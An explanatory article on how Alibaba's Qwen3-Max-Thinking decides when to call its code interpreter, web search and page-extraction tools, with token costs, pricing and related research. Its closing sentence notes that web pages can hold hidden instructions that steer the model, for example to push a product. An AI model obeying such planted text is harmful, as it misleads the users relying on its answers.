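# Adaptive tool calling in Qwen3-Max-Thinking: search, memory and code interpreter

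## The model and what Alibaba announced

Qwen3-Max-Thinking is a large language model that Alibaba, the Chinese e-commerce and cloud computing company, released on 26 January 2026. At launch it was the flagship for difficult reasoning in Qwen, a family of models that Alibaba's cloud division has been releasing since 2023. The model can search the web, look up stored facts about the user, and write and run short Python programs. Alibaba says the model chooses when to use each of these tools, without the user switching anything on. The company calls this adaptive tool use.

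### How a language model uses a tool

A language model is a program that continues text by repeatedly computing which piece is likely to come next and adding a piece to the end. These pieces, called tokens, are often whole words and sometimes parts of words. Alibaba Cloud's *Models*, a guide for developers, equates a million tokens with roughly 750,000 English words. VentureBeat reported that at launch Alibaba charged $1.20 per million tokens the model read, for requests of up to about 32,000 tokens, and $6.00 per million tokens it wrote.

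A model's learned knowledge is stored in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that stay fixed during use. Any other information it uses has to be in the context, all the text available to the model when it generates its next token. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's context holds up to 262,144 tokens, according to TestingCatalog, a site that follows AI product releases. That is a little under 200,000 words by Alibaba's rule of thumb.

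Suppose someone asks a language model without tools for the monthly payment on a 25-year mortgage of £200,000 at today's average interest rate. Mortgage rates change from week to week, but the model's parameters reflect only its training text, so it may give an old or invented rate. It may also get the arithmetic wrong. For a loan L, a monthly interest rate r and n monthly payments, the payment is L × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n), and over 25 years n is 300. A model that answers immediately has to produce the result of a 300th power by predicting digits, which can easily be plausible but wrong.

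Reasoning models, which developers have trained to write out a long chain of intermediate steps before answering, do better on the arithmetic. Given the mortgage question, such a model might write down the formula, convert the yearly rate into a monthly one, multiply in stages, and compare the result with a rough estimate. Each step becomes part of the context, so the model can use it in the next step. Users wait longer and pay more because these steps consist of tokens, like any other text. Reasoning also can't supply this week's mortgage rate if the rate is in neither the parameters nor the context.

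Tools fill that gap. A tool call is a structured request that the model writes as text. Outside software carries it out and returns the result, also as text. For the mortgage, the model might first write a request to search for the current average rate. Software on Alibaba's servers runs the search and adds the results to the context. If the results give a rate of 5 percent, the model can write a few lines of Python that apply the formula at that rate. A second piece of software runs the program and returns 1,169.18, and the model writes in its answer that the payment would be about £1,169 a month.

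The model can still make mistakes under this division of labour. It could skip the search and trust a rate from its training data, or search and then copy the wrong figure from the results. It could also waste time and money searching for things it already knows. Access to a search engine therefore guarantees little unless the model also has some skill in judging when to search.

Alibaba offers tools in two forms. Built-in tools, such as web search and the code interpreter (which runs Python written by the model), run on Alibaba's servers and need little setup. With function calling, a developer supplies functions, such as one that books a meeting, and the developer's software runs them when the model calls them. The adaptive tool use that Alibaba announced in January applies to the built-in tools.

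### The January 2026 release

The Qwen team announced the model in a post on X on 26 January, which TestingCatalog reproduced. Users could try it in Qwen Chat, Alibaba's chatbot, and developers could access it as qwen3-max-2026-01-23 through Model Studio, Alibaba Cloud's platform for building on its models. The date in the name identifies a snapshot, or fixed version, of the model. Alibaba had offered an early preview in late 2025. Digital Watch's *Qwen3-Max-Thinking hits perfect scores as Alibaba raises the bar on AI reasoning* reported that the preview scored 100 percent on two mathematics contests, AIME 2025 and HMMT.

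The model has over one trillion parameters, according to an article that Alibaba Cloud republished from Alizila, Alibaba Group's news site. Song reports in *Alibaba launches Qwen3-Max-Thinking, targets top-tier AI reasoning performance* that Alibaba trained it on more than 36 trillion tokens. Alibaba then refined it with large-scale reinforcement learning, which scores a model's own attempts and makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely.

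Alibaba publishes the weights of many smaller Qwen models, but it sells only access to Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The weights are the file of a model's parameters, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own machines, study its internals or train it further. Without the weights, outside researchers can send Qwen3-Max-Thinking questions and record its responses, but they cannot look inside the model to see what drives a decision to search.

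Despite its name, the January snapshot of Qwen3-Max-Thinking combines a thinking mode and a non-thinking mode, as TestingCatalog described. In thinking mode the model writes out its chain of reasoning before answering, and in non-thinking mode it replies directly. Developers choose between them with the enable_thinking setting. The Hong Kong Polytechnic University (PolyU, 2026) presented them to its staff and students as two variants, Qwen3-Max-Thinking and Qwen3-Max-Instruct, both dated 2026-01-23. The choice of mode matters for tool use because the model can call tools in the middle of its reasoning only in thinking mode. There, it can search, read the results, and continue reasoning with them.

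### What Alibaba claimed

In its launch post, *Pushing Qwen3-Max-Thinking Beyond its Limits*, Alibaba Cloud claimed that the model "autonomously selects and leverages" its built-in Search, Memory and Code Interpreter during conversations, whereas earlier approaches "required users to manually select tools before each task". Memory here means facts about a user that are stored outside the model and can be retrieved in later conversations.

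In the mortgage example, a user of an older chatbot had to realise that the question needed a live rate and press a search button before sending it. Someone who forgot would have received an answer from the model's parameters alone, perhaps with no sign that the rate was stale. With adaptive tool calling, the user no longer has to choose whether to search. This is more convenient, and it may also make answers more accurate, because the people least likely to press the button are those who do not realise that the model's training data is out of date. The risk now is that the model fails to search when it should, in which case the user may never learn that a search would have helped.

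Alibaba's claim of novelty was that the model, rather than the user, chose which tools to use. It did not name the earlier products it was comparing against, and it did not say that no other company's model could choose its own tools. The claim was also not simply that a Qwen model had tools. By April 2026, Alibaba's model list showed built-in tools for older Qwen3-Max snapshots too, including one dated September 2025.

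The launch post also presents adaptive tool use as a feature of Qwen Chat. It mentions the developer version separately, and its sample program for developers turns on thinking but lists no tools. The two versions also appear to offer different tools. TestingCatalog's description of the Model Studio version covers web search, a web extractor (a tool that opens a given web page and returns its content) and the code interpreter. Neither that description nor the examples of built-in tools in Alibaba's developer guide include memory. Anyone who tests the model through Model Studio may therefore not be testing the product that Alibaba described to the public.

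Besides adaptive tool use, Alibaba named a second innovation, a "heavy mode" that uses extra computation for several rounds of attempts and self-reflection before the model answers.

### What Alibaba disclosed, and what it left out

Little public information is available for a model of this size. Alibaba devotes one sentence to how the model learned to use tools, mentioning a first stage of fine-tuning and a second stage of training with two kinds of feedback. The launch post calls this training "focused" and the Alizila article calls it "extensive", but neither gives figures. In the paragraph that describes the training, Alibaba also says that search and memory reduce hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact), again without figures.

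Alibaba disclosed more about results. The launch post has a table comparing the model's scores on 19 benchmarks with those of four competing models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek. The third source, Alibaba's developer documentation, is often the most informative about tool use, since programmers need to know what to send and what they will get back. However, it describes how the tools behave from the outside and contains little about why the model calls one.

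There is no technical report, the long paper in which a developer sets out a model's design and training. Alibaba asks researchers who want to cite Qwen3-Max-Thinking to cite the launch post. Among the things it has not published are:

- The training data. Alibaba refers to "diverse tasks" without saying what they were, how many there were, or what share of them could be solved without any tool. A model that practises only on questions needing a search may learn to search every time.
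- The algorithm. Reinforcement learning comes in many varieties, and they differ in how they assign credit when an attempt includes a dozen tool calls and only one of them helped.
- The reward weights, meaning how much each kind of feedback counted towards an attempt's score. It is not known, for instance, whether the model lost anything for an unnecessary search.
- How often the model calls each tool. Without such figures an outsider cannot tell whether it searches on one question in ten or on nearly all of them, and "adaptive" could describe either.

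Outsiders could estimate only the last of these, by sending the model many questions and counting the calls. Alibaba would have to provide the others.

Alibaba has also disclosed little about later models in its top-tier Max line, and even less about Qwen3.7-Max. It did not disclose that model's parameter count, architecture, training data or methods, according to *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power*. Alibaba did describe the model's reinforcement learning at a high level.

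### Where the model stands in December 2026

Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in February 2026 and the first Qwen3.6 models in April. By 24 April, three months after the launch of qwen3-max-2026-01-23, Alibaba's developer guide listed it among the "legacy" models that the company no longer recommended, and suggested Qwen3.6 or Qwen3.5 for new projects. Alibaba recommended qwen3.6-max-preview for the most demanding reasoning, but listed it as lacking the built-in tools that the cheaper qwen3.6-plus had, so it was not a straightforward upgrade for anyone who relied on them.

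Qwen3.7-Max followed in May, also with closed weights. Alibaba released Qwen3.8-Max in August, with 2.4 trillion parameters, about 95 billion of which are used for any one token. *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang* noted that it was the first Max model whose weights people could download, although the downloadable version handles only text and has a shorter context than the one Alibaba hosts. Alibaba released an updated snapshot on 2 September and advertised it as better at coordinating several tools, which suggests the company was still working on this ability about seven months after presenting it as an innovation.

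The current flagship is Qwen4-Max. TechNode's *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max with lower API prices and a million-token context window* (2026) dates its general release to 16 November, after a limited preview that began on 11 November. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open weights*, reports that the model has 2.4 trillion parameters and costs $1.50 per million input tokens, and that Alibaba has gone back to keeping the weights closed. Alibaba Cloud's *Model releases and updates* lists web search and tool calling, which were among the headline features in January, alongside other features such as image and video input.

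It is unclear whether developers can still use the January snapshot. Alibaba Cloud's *Model decommissioning policy* counts dated versions like this one as stable models and requires at least three months' notice to customers before a stable model stops working. Alibaba retired one batch of models on 10 October 2026 and plans to retire another on 19 January 2027, but the policy doesn't name the models, which are listed in separate announcements. Alibaba Cloud's earlier *Notice on the Decommissioning of Certain Historical Mainline Models* scheduled the older qwen-max for removal on 13 July 2026 and listed nothing from the Qwen3-Max series.

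EmpirioLabs, a company that resells access to AI models, gives 10 October 2026 as the end date for qwen3-max-preview on its page *Qwen3 Max Preview*. That is a different model, first released in September 2025, and the date applies only to EmpirioLabs' own service. None of these notices gives a retirement date for qwen3-max-2026-01-23 by name.

The date Alibaba ends service matters more for this model than it would for one with open weights, because no one outside the company holds a copy. After that date, requests to the snapshot will fail, and only Alibaba could answer questions about the model's tool use that researchers had not already tested, such as how often it searched unnecessarily.

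## The code interpreter, and how a tool call interrupts reasoning

When a reasoning model calls a tool, it stops partway through its reasoning, waits for the result, and continues with that result added to its context. This loop is the same for a search engine and a Python interpreter. It is easiest to follow with the code interpreter, because Alibaba has published examples with token counts and anyone with Python can check the results.

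### The four stages of a request

Alibaba Cloud's *Code interpreter*, a guide for developers, divides the handling of a request into four stages:

1. Thinking: the model analyses the question and plans an approach.
2. Code execution: the model writes a Python program and the server runs it.
3. Result integration: the model reads the program's output and decides what to do next.
4. Response: the model writes its answer to the user.

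The second and third stages can repeat, so the model can run a program, look at the output and write another.

*Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls* (2025), a paper on the software that runs language models, describes the handover between model and tool. When the model finishes writing a call, the software stops generating and removes the request from the current batch. Once the tool returns a result, the software starts a new request containing the original prompt, the model's text so far, and the tool's output. Generation has to stop because the model would otherwise predict what comes after the call, which is usually text that looks like a result.

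Developers who supply their own functions have to build this loop themselves. The sample program in Alibaba Cloud's API reference page *Create a response* runs each function the model calls, adds the call and its result to the conversation, and sends the whole conversation back. It repeats this until the model makes no more calls. With a built-in tool, Alibaba's servers run the loop, so the developer sends one request and gets one response, although the model may have run several times in between.

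Alibaba runs the programs in a sandbox, an environment isolated from the rest of its systems, to limit the damage a faulty or malicious program can do. The guide does not specify which Python packages the sandbox includes, how long a program can run, or whether it can access the internet.

### A worked example: 123 to the power 21

Alibaba's main example, which asks for 123 to the power of 21, is older than the model it now illustrates. The 7 November 2025 version of Alibaba Cloud's *Code interpreter* has the same example, with the same token counts and request identifier, but gives the model's name as qwen3-max-preview. Alibaba later swapped in the names of newer models. One sample output in the March 2026 guide has a timestamp from 31 October 2025 next to the name of the January 2026 snapshot. The examples are therefore good evidence of how the loop works, but not of how accurate the January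 model is.

The model first reads 287 tokens. The question is only eight words long, so most of these must be text that Alibaba's software adds, presumably including a description of the code interpreter. The model then writes 101 tokens. Alibaba counts 68 of them as thinking, in which the model plans a Python program. The other 33 are probably mostly the call itself. The program is a single expression, `123**21`, which means 123 to the power of 21.

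At this point generation stops and the server runs the program, which outputs 77269364466549865653073473388030061522211723. When the model starts writing again, the input token count has risen from 287 to 734. Alibaba sums usage across all passes in a request, so the second pass must have had 734 − 287 = 447 input tokens.

| | Tokens read | Tokens written |
|---|---|---|
| First pass, up to the call | 287 | 101 |
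| Second pass, after the result | 447 | 162 |
| Total | 734 | 263 |

Alibaba does not break down the 447 tokens, but they seem to consist of the original 287, the 101 that the model had written, and 59 for the result and its formatting. The result has 44 digits, and the model seems to use about one token per digit, since it spent 50 tokens on the last part of its answer, "21 is:" and the number.

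In the second pass, the model used 103 thinking tokens, more than before the call, although no calculation remained. It restated the question and decided to present the result clearly, then copied the number correctly into its answer.

At the January model's launch prices, the whole exchange would cost about a quarter of a cent.

### Why the model reads its context again

A language model writes each new token using intermediate values it has computed for all the earlier tokens. The software keeps these values in the graphics processor's memory, in a store called the KV cache. The model fills the cache as it reads the prompt, then adds a little with each new token. As long as it keeps writing, it doesn't have to process the earlier text again.

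When the model calls a tool, the server must decide what to do with the cache while it waits. *Astraea* (2025), a paper on scheduling this kind of work, describes two options. The server can keep the cache in memory, which lets the model resume quickly but leaves less room for other users' requests, or it can delete the cache and have the model process the entire context again when the result arrives. Many systems also store the values for recently used prompts and reuse them when the same text comes back. This saves computation, but *Optimizing Agentic Language Model Inference via Speculative Tool Calls* notes that the system still has to remove the request, reschedule it and manage the stored values.

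Alibaba has not disclosed which method its servers use. Whatever the method, the earlier text in the example counts as input a second time, and customers pay for input tokens.

The cost of one call is small, but it grows quickly with the number of calls. Suppose the original prompt has P tokens, and each call adds a tokens to the context, counting both the model's writing and the tool's result. A request with k calls then needs k + 1 passes, and the total number of input tokens is

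(k + 1) × P + a × k(k + 1)/2.

With P = 287, a = 160 and k = 1, this gives the 734 tokens in Alibaba's example. Ten calls of the same size give 11,957, although the final context is only 1,887 tokens long. If each call added 3,000 tokens, as a program that prints a large table might, ten calls would use 168,157 input tokens. That would cost about 20 cents at launch prices, compared with under 4 cents for reading the final context once.

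Discounts for cached text could reduce these figures, but Alibaba's sample response for 12 to the power of 3 used 1,160 input tokens, none of them from the cache. That sample also had web search and the web extractor switched on, as Alibaba recommends for best results. The descriptions of these extra tools probably explain why it used more input than the harder calculation, 123 to the power of 21. For current models, Alibaba offers a session cache that developers can turn on once a conversation exceeds 1,024 tokens. Alibaba says it saves work between a developer's requests, but does not say whether it also applies between the passes within one request.

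A growing context can also reach the model's limit. Alibaba's Responses API, one of its interfaces for developers, now limits input to about 80 percent of a model's context window and reserves the rest for tool calls and reasoning. It cuts off excess input without reporting an error, so a developer who sends a very long document may not notice that the model never received part of it.

### What the interpreter leaves unchecked

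The interpreter ensures that Python runs the program as written, but it does not check that the program answers the question or that the model's later statements about the result are true. Two of Alibaba's own examples contain errors of this kind.

In one of them, another run of the 123 to the power of 21 question, the answer gives the result as a number "with a total of 43 digits", but it has 44. The model almost certainly estimated the length itself instead of having Python count the digits with len(str(123**21)). A reader cannot confirm this because the sample comes from an interface that hides the code.

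In the other example, the model is asked to run the interpreter twice, first to calculate 123 to the power of 23 and then to divide the result by 5. The first program returns the exact 49-digit answer, 1169008215014432917465348578887506800769541157267. In its thinking, the model says it will use "this exact value" for the division. It copies all 49 digits correctly into a second program, divides by 5 with Python's ordinary division sign, and gets 2.338016430028866e+47. This is scientific notation for a number with 48 digits before the decimal point, rounded to its first 16 digits. The exact answer is 233801643002886583493069715777501360153908231453.4.

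The loss of precision is normal Python behavior. Python stores whole numbers exactly, however long they are, but ordinary division returns a floating-point number, which holds only about 16 significant digits. The model could have computed the whole-number quotient and the remainder instead, which would have given an exact result. An approximation may be all a user needs, but the model's answer puts an equals sign before the rounded value and does not mention the rounding.

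These slips remain after several revisions of the documentation. Alibaba Cloud's *代码解释器*, the current Chinese version of the guide, still includes both examples. It recommends the interpreter for exact calculations, such as converting timestamps, to ensure accurate results. The advice is sound for the calculation itself, but users who need exact figures should also read the program and compare its output with the answer.

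### Rules for developers

How easily they can do that depends on which of Alibaba's three interfaces they use. The Responses API and the Chat Completions API follow formats that OpenAI introduced, and DashScope is Alibaba's own. According to Qwen's *Code interpreter*, a shorter guide from April 2026, Chat Completions and DashScope work with the interpreter only if the developer accepts streaming, in which the response arrives piece by piece as the model writes it.

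| Interface | Returns the program | Returns the program's output | Requires streaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses API | Yes | Yes | No |
| Chat Completions API | No | No | Yes |
| DashScope | Yes | Only if the model repeats it | Yes |

The Chat Completions API sends nothing at all while a program is running, so users see the model's thinking pause and then resume.

In March 2026, Alibaba's guide used the January snapshot in examples for all three interfaces. The current Chinese version recommends the Qwen3-Max series only for Chat Completions and DashScope, and the list of models supported by the Responses API no longer includes any Qwen3-Max model. Developers who still use the series can therefore see its programs through DashScope, but they no longer have a documented way to get the programs' output directly.

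Two other rules applied to the January model:

- Thinking mode is required. This still holds for the current flagship, Qwen4-Max, and for Qwen3.8-Max and Qwen3.7-Max.
- Developers cannot use the interpreter and function calling in the same request, and trying to do so produces an error. It is unclear whether this still holds. The current Chinese guide keeps the rule, but the current reference page for the Responses API says that built-in tools and developers' own functions "can be used together".

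The second rule affects many practical applications. For example, a shop's assistant might need one function to look up a customer's orders and the interpreter to total them. The developer would have to split the work into separate requests or write a function that runs Python on the shop's own servers.

The code interpreter has been free since at least November 2025, apart from the extra tokens, but Alibaba now describes the free pricing as temporary. Alibaba charges separately for web searches.

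### What code execution adds to reasoning

The controlled evidence on whether running code improves answers comes from models other than Qwen3-Max-Thinking. The clearest study is *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026), which starts from a problem with earlier comparisons. When a model writes and runs a program instead of reasoning in words, it expresses the solution as code, and a computer carries out the steps. Either difference could explain a better score.

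To separate them, the researchers gave six models the same problems under three conditions. In the first, the model reasoned in ordinary language. In the second, it wrote a Python program and then worked through the code without running it. In the third, Python ran that program. The test covered 40 kinds of task, including arithmetic, sorting and finding routes through networks, with 1,113 distinct problems and three runs of each.

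The models solved 17.21 percent of the problems by reasoning in language and 17.37 percent by writing code and working through it themselves, a difference small enough to be chance. When Python ran the code, they solved 48.84 percent, so nearly all the gain came from having a computer execute it.

Tong and colleagues also found that in 33.08 percent of all cases, running the program in Python gave the right answer and the model's own working did not. The reverse happened in only 1.61 percent, for example when the program was faulty but the model reached the right answer anyway. The difference between these figures is the 31.47-point advantage of running the code.

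Even with Python, more than half the attempts failed because the program was wrong or did not run. Qwen3-Max-Thinking may be able to fix such programs because it can read the output and try again, which the models in this experiment could not do. However, the six models were mostly small or older, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. A strong reasoning model makes fewer mistakes without code, so it may have less to gain from using it. The researchers report that their findings generally held in a smaller test with frontier models.

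The benefit also seems to grow with the length of a calculation. *Improved Accuracy Scaling with Problem Complexity in LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) trained copies of Qwen3-8B, a much smaller Qwen model, on the same 1,353 school mathematics questions. One copy learned from solutions in words and another from Python programs. The copy that reasoned in words scored 69 percent on new problems that needed two operations and 11 percent on those that needed six. The copy that wrote Python scored at least 86 percent throughout. The gap is probably smaller for a model that can think at length and check its work, because these copies were small and had learned to imitate worked solutions.

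Repeated access to an interpreter can make up for a lack of reasoning training. *Code-enabled language models can outperform reasoning models on diverse tasks* (2025) tested ordinary models that could write and run code over several turns, as in Alibaba's loop. These models were given a few examples but no further training, and overall they matched or beat reasoning models.

Tools do not always help, however. Yuan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Small Model as Master Orchestrator*, tested four models with and without a Python sandbox and a Wikipedia search tool. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, a Qwen model without a separate thinking mode, did worse with the tools. Its average over eight benchmarks fell from 62.06 to 59.69 percent. Its score on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest fell from 77.50 to 66.67 percent, or about three fewer of the 30 problems solved on average. The benchmark average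 rose from 61.83 to 64.82 percent for GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, and from 40.58 to 46.70 percent for a Qwen model specialised for programming. It barely changed for the fourth model, a small Qwen model.

The researchers included these results as a baseline for their own system and did not investigate the drop. The models had both tools at once, so the search tool may have caused part of it. But the same tools helped some models and hurt another, which suggests that the result depends on how well a model uses them. *ToolLibGen* (2025) similarly found that models writing programs did not always do better than models reasoning in words.

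Final scores can also hide a decline in reasoning. *From Proof to Program* (2025) tested models on 1,679 competition mathematics problems for which Python is useful but not enough. The interpreter raised the share of correct final answers by up to 19.3 percentage points. Yet in side-by-side comparisons of the reasoning, models without the tool won up to 41.5 percent more often, and the reasoning became less coherent the more often a model ran code. Errors shifted from arithmetic mistakes to faulty logic and unjustified assumptions. For instance, a model might test a claim for many numbers and then treat it as proved. This may not matter to someone who only needs a number, but it matters to a student or an engineer who needs to know why the answer is right. Further training that rewarded models for using a program's output to support an argument, not replace it, improved both the answers and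 the reasoning.

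## Search and reading web pages

Qwen3-Max-Thinking has two built-in tools for finding information online. Web search returns a list of results for a query, and the web extractor opens a page. Both use the same loop as the code interpreter. The result of a search depends on how the model words the query, what the search engine has indexed, and whether the pages are correct, whereas a calculation gives the same result every time.

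### What the search tool returns

The Responses API returns the model's search query and the URLs of the pages found, according to Alibaba Cloud's *OpenAI Responses API reference*, updated the day after the launch. DashScope can also return each page's title.

Alibaba does not document the text that the model receives from a search, but judging by token counts, it is probably a short excerpt of each page. In a sample from Alibaba Cloud's *Web search*, a request for Alibaba's stock price returns nine pages and uses 2,004 input tokens in total. That is at most about 220 tokens per page, or one long paragraph. The total is similar in a later edition, where a question about the weather in Hangzhou might use 10 input tokens without a search and 1,953 with one.

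Alibaba says its system extracts the key terms from a user's question, masks sensitive details, and rewrites the query several times before sending it to the search engine. This protects users' privacy but makes bad results harder to diagnose. Alibaba does not say whether it shows developers the query from before or after this rewriting.

### Opening a page with a goal

The model calls the web extractor with one or more URLs and a goal that describes the information to find. The tool returns what Alibaba calls a summary of the extracted content, so the model may never receive the page itself.

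Alibaba's reference includes a sample in which a developer asks the model to find the Alibaba Cloud website and extract key information. In its thinking, the model plans to search for the address and then open the site. The search returns two addresses, and the model opens the first with the goal of extracting a long list of information, including the company's profile, main products, latest news and free trials. The extractor returns headings copied from the site under "Evidence in page" and a description of the company in new words under "Summary". The model then writes its answer.

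This sample shows the format of the calls but not their real token usage. Alibaba has shortened the sample, and the search query in it is "Web search", which looks like a placeholder. The input count is only 45 tokens, too few to include the text from the page.

Alibaba does not disclose how the extractor produces its summary. It almost certainly uses a language model, since the summary has to respond to a goal written in ordinary language. Research systems with similar tools work this way. *QUEST* (2026), for example, describes a search agent whose page-reading tool uses its own prompt to produce a structured digest instead of returning the page's raw code.

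Summaries save space, since a long article could take up tens of thousands of tokens that the model would have to process again after every later tool call. But the model cannot use anything the summary omits. If the goal is only to find a company's revenue, the summary may leave out a footnote saying the company later corrected the figure. To see the footnote, the model would have to open the page again with a different goal, and it has no particular reason to do so.

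### A question that needs two searches

Suppose a user asks for the current population of the city where the architect of the Sydney Opera House grew up. The model might proceed as follows:

1. It searches for "Sydney Opera House architect home city population".
2. Most of the results are about Sydney, but one is a biography of the architect, Jørn Utzon.
3. It opens the biography with the goal "Find out where Jørn Utzon grew up". The extractor returns a sentence about his childhood in Aalborg, Denmark, followed by a short summary.
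4. It searches again, this time for "Aalborg city population 2026".
5. It finds a recent figure from Denmark's statistics office and gives it in the answer, with the date.

The example is invented, but its steps follow the same order as a sample response that Alibaba Cloud publishes for its current models: a search, a page extraction, more reasoning, a second search and an answer. The model could not have written the second query at the start, because that query depends on what the biography says. A system that searched only once, using the user's question as the query, might have answered with the population of Sydney.

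### The agent and agent_max strategies

Developers who use Chat Completions or DashScope choose a search strategy, which limits what the model can do. Qwen's *Web search* guide describes the two strategies that apply to Qwen3-Max. With `agent`, the default, the model decides when and how often to search. With `agent_max`, it can also read full pages using the web extractor.

The guide mentions multiple searches only under agent_max, but according to a comment in Alibaba's January sample code, agent can also search over several rounds. The difference is therefore that only agent_max lets the model open pages. With agent, the model could answer the Aalborg question only if an excerpt in the search results mentioned where Utzon grew up.

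| Model | Thinking mode | Non-thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| qwen3-max-2025-09-23 | agent | agent |
| qwen3-max-2026-01-23 | agent or agent_max | agent |
| qwen3.5-plus | agent or agent_max | agent or agent_max |

The January snapshot can read web pages only in thinking mode, and Alibaba does not explain why. Qwen3.5-Plus, released a month later, had no such restriction.

The Responses API has no strategy setting. Developers instead list the tools they want to allow, and listing the web extractor along with web search has much the same effect as agent_max. The extractor does not work without web search, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Web extractor*.

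Two other strategies, turbo and max, serve other models. Turbo is faster, and max consults several search engines. Both let developers restrict a search to particular websites or to recent pages, which agent and agent_max do not allow. A hospital using agent_max, for example, could not use the search settings to limit its assistant to official medical sites.

Alibaba has since phased out the name agent_max. An edition of Alibaba Cloud's search guide that covers Qwen3.8 still lists it, but only for Qwen3-Max in thinking mode. The newest edition, which covers Qwen4-Max, lists neither agent_max nor Qwen3-Max. Qwen4-Max can still search over several rounds and read pages, but does so through the Responses API.

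### What a search costs

In January 2026, Alibaba charged $10.00 per 1,000 searches internationally and about $0.57 in mainland China. Page extraction was free for a limited time. Developers also paid the model's normal input token price for any text the tools added to the context.

If a question takes five searches and adds 20,000 tokens of page text, the searches cost 5 cents at the international price. Reading the text once costs another 2.4 cents at the January model's launch price of $1.20 per million input tokens.

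However, the model reads most of the text more than once, because each new call makes it process its context again. If each of the five searches adds 4,000 tokens, the model reads the first batch five times, the second four times, and so on. The total is 4,000 × (5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1) = 60,000 input tokens, which cost 7.2 cents.

| | Text read once | Text read again after each call |
|---|---|---|
| Five searches | 5.0 cents | 5.0 cents |
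| Page text | 2.4 cents | 7.2 cents |
| Total | 7.4 cents | 12.2 cents |

These totals leave out the question, the model's thinking and the answer. In mainland China, the five searches would cost about 0.3 cents, so the text would account for nearly all the bill.

Search prices have barely changed since. The newest guide lists 4 yuan per 1,000 searches in Beijing, Virginia, Hong Kong, Tokyo and Frankfurt, and 73.39 yuan in Singapore, about 18 times as much. Alibaba Cloud says extraction is still free "for a limited time". With Qwen4-Max, at $1.50 per million input tokens, the same question would cost between 8 and 14 cents at the Singapore search price.

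Caching can reduce the higher figure. *Qwen3.7-Max Adds Speed and Power* reported that, for Qwen3.7-Max, text already stored on the server costs $0.25 per million tokens instead of $2.50.

Developers can't always work out the bill from the search count in a response. Alibaba charges for searches that return results, but in several of its interfaces the count goes up as soon as the system decides that a search is needed, even if the search fails.

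### Tongyi DeepResearch, a related system

Alibaba has published more about the tools in its research systems than about those in Qwen3-Max-Thinking. One such system is Tongyi DeepResearch, a much smaller model that the company's Tongyi Lab built for long research tasks. The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025) describes a similar set of tools, but Alibaba has not said whether the two systems share any components, so Qwen3-Max-Thinking's tools may work differently.

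The *Tongyi DeepResearch Technical Report* reproduces the instructions that the model receives before each task. They define every tool in JSON, a standard text format for structured data. Each definition gives the tool's name, a plain-English description, and the inputs it accepts. The text that Alibaba's software adds to Qwen3-Max requests probably looks similar.

Tongyi DeepResearch can search Google and Google Scholar, open web pages, run Python and read uploaded files. *Scaling Agents via Continual Pre-training* (2025) describes the same five tools in more detail for another model, AgentFounder. AgentFounder's search tool accepts several queries at once and returns the top ten results for each, with a title, a short excerpt and a URL. Its page-reading tool, visit, pairs each page with a goal, much like Alibaba's web extractor. The version of visit in *SlimSearcher* (2026) requires a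 goal, so the model must state what it is looking for to open a page.

The Python tool has an unusual format in which the model writes its program after the JSON request instead of inside it. JSON requires special codes for quotation marks and line breaks, so a model writing a long program inside the request could easily get one wrong, even if the program itself was correct.

*CORE* (2026), for example, adapts Tongyi DeepResearch's search and visit tools to a fixed collection of documents. Search results show up to 512 tokens of each document, while the extractor can read up to 95,000. That is more than a third of Qwen3-Max-Thinking's context, so the model could not fit three documents of this length if it read them directly. The extractor misses anything after the first 95,000 tokens of a document.

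### Where search goes wrong

A capable model can still fail if its search tool is poor. In *InfoAgent*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained a search agent based on Qwen3-14B, a small Qwen model, and tested it on BrowseComp, a set of questions whose answers are hard to find online. They compared their own web search tool with a simpler one that retrieves passages from a stored copy of Wikipedia.

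| Tool used in training | Tool used in the test | Correct answers | Tool calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own web search | Own web search | 10.0% | 33.5 |
| Wikipedia only | Own web search | 6.7% | 20.0 |
| Wikipedia only | Wikipedia only | 1.0% | 18.1 |

Giving the Wikipedia-trained model the better search tool only at test time raised its score from 1.0 to 6.7 percent. Some of this gain must come from access to pages outside Wikipedia rather than from better ranking of the results. A search agent's score depends on both its model and its search engine, so Alibaba could alter Qwen3-Max-Thinking's accuracy by switching search engines without changing the model.

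The model also has to write good queries and try something different when one fails. Zhang and colleagues trained another version of their agent without first showing it examples of successful searches. It made fewer calls, averaging 9.7 per question, and repeated the same query more often. It answered 3.0 percent of the BrowseComp questions correctly, compared with 10.0 percent for the version that had seen the examples.

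Even with a good query, the model may be unable to read the page it needs. The researchers could not retrieve the main text of nearly 15 percent of websites, because the sites block automated visitors. Their tool then falls back on the search engine's excerpt of about 20 words. Alibaba does not document what its extractor does in this situation. If the model answers from an excerpt, the user may have no way of knowing that it never read the page.

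An agent that reads too much can also run out of context. Zhang and colleagues found that an agent trained on examples with at least ten tool calls ran out on 80 percent of BrowseComp questions, compared with 5 percent for an agent trained on shorter examples. The first agent was still more accurate, at 7.1 percent against 2.8 percent, so the extra searching was useful despite the overflow. Both agents had a context limit of about 32,000 tokens. Qwen3-Max-Thinking's limit is roughly eight times as large, which makes the problem less pressing but does not remove it.

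A page can also be accurate but out of date. Alibaba warns that when its older qwen-max model is asked for a share price on a day when the market is closed, it repeats whatever price the search finds. According to the Qwen3.8 edition of the search guide, qwen3-max detects that there was no trading and includes this in its answer. The improvement comes from the model's reasoning about dates, since the search results could be identical in both cases.

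Even on trading days, the reported share price can be uncertain. In two of Alibaba's samples for qwen3-max, the same question and nearly the same nine pages lead to different "latest" US prices for Alibaba's shares, $159.84 and $160.40. The price may have moved between the two runs, or the pages may have listed different prices. Neither answer includes a time or a source page for its figure.

A model can misread a page that is correct and current. In the Aalborg example, a page might list the populations of the city and of the surrounding municipality, which has nearly twice as many people. With agent_max, the extractor could put the wrong figure in its summary, or the model could pick the wrong one from a correct summary. In either case, the user would see a precise number from an official source.

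Web pages may also contain text written to steer the model, such as hidden instructions to recommend a product, and the model may follow them.

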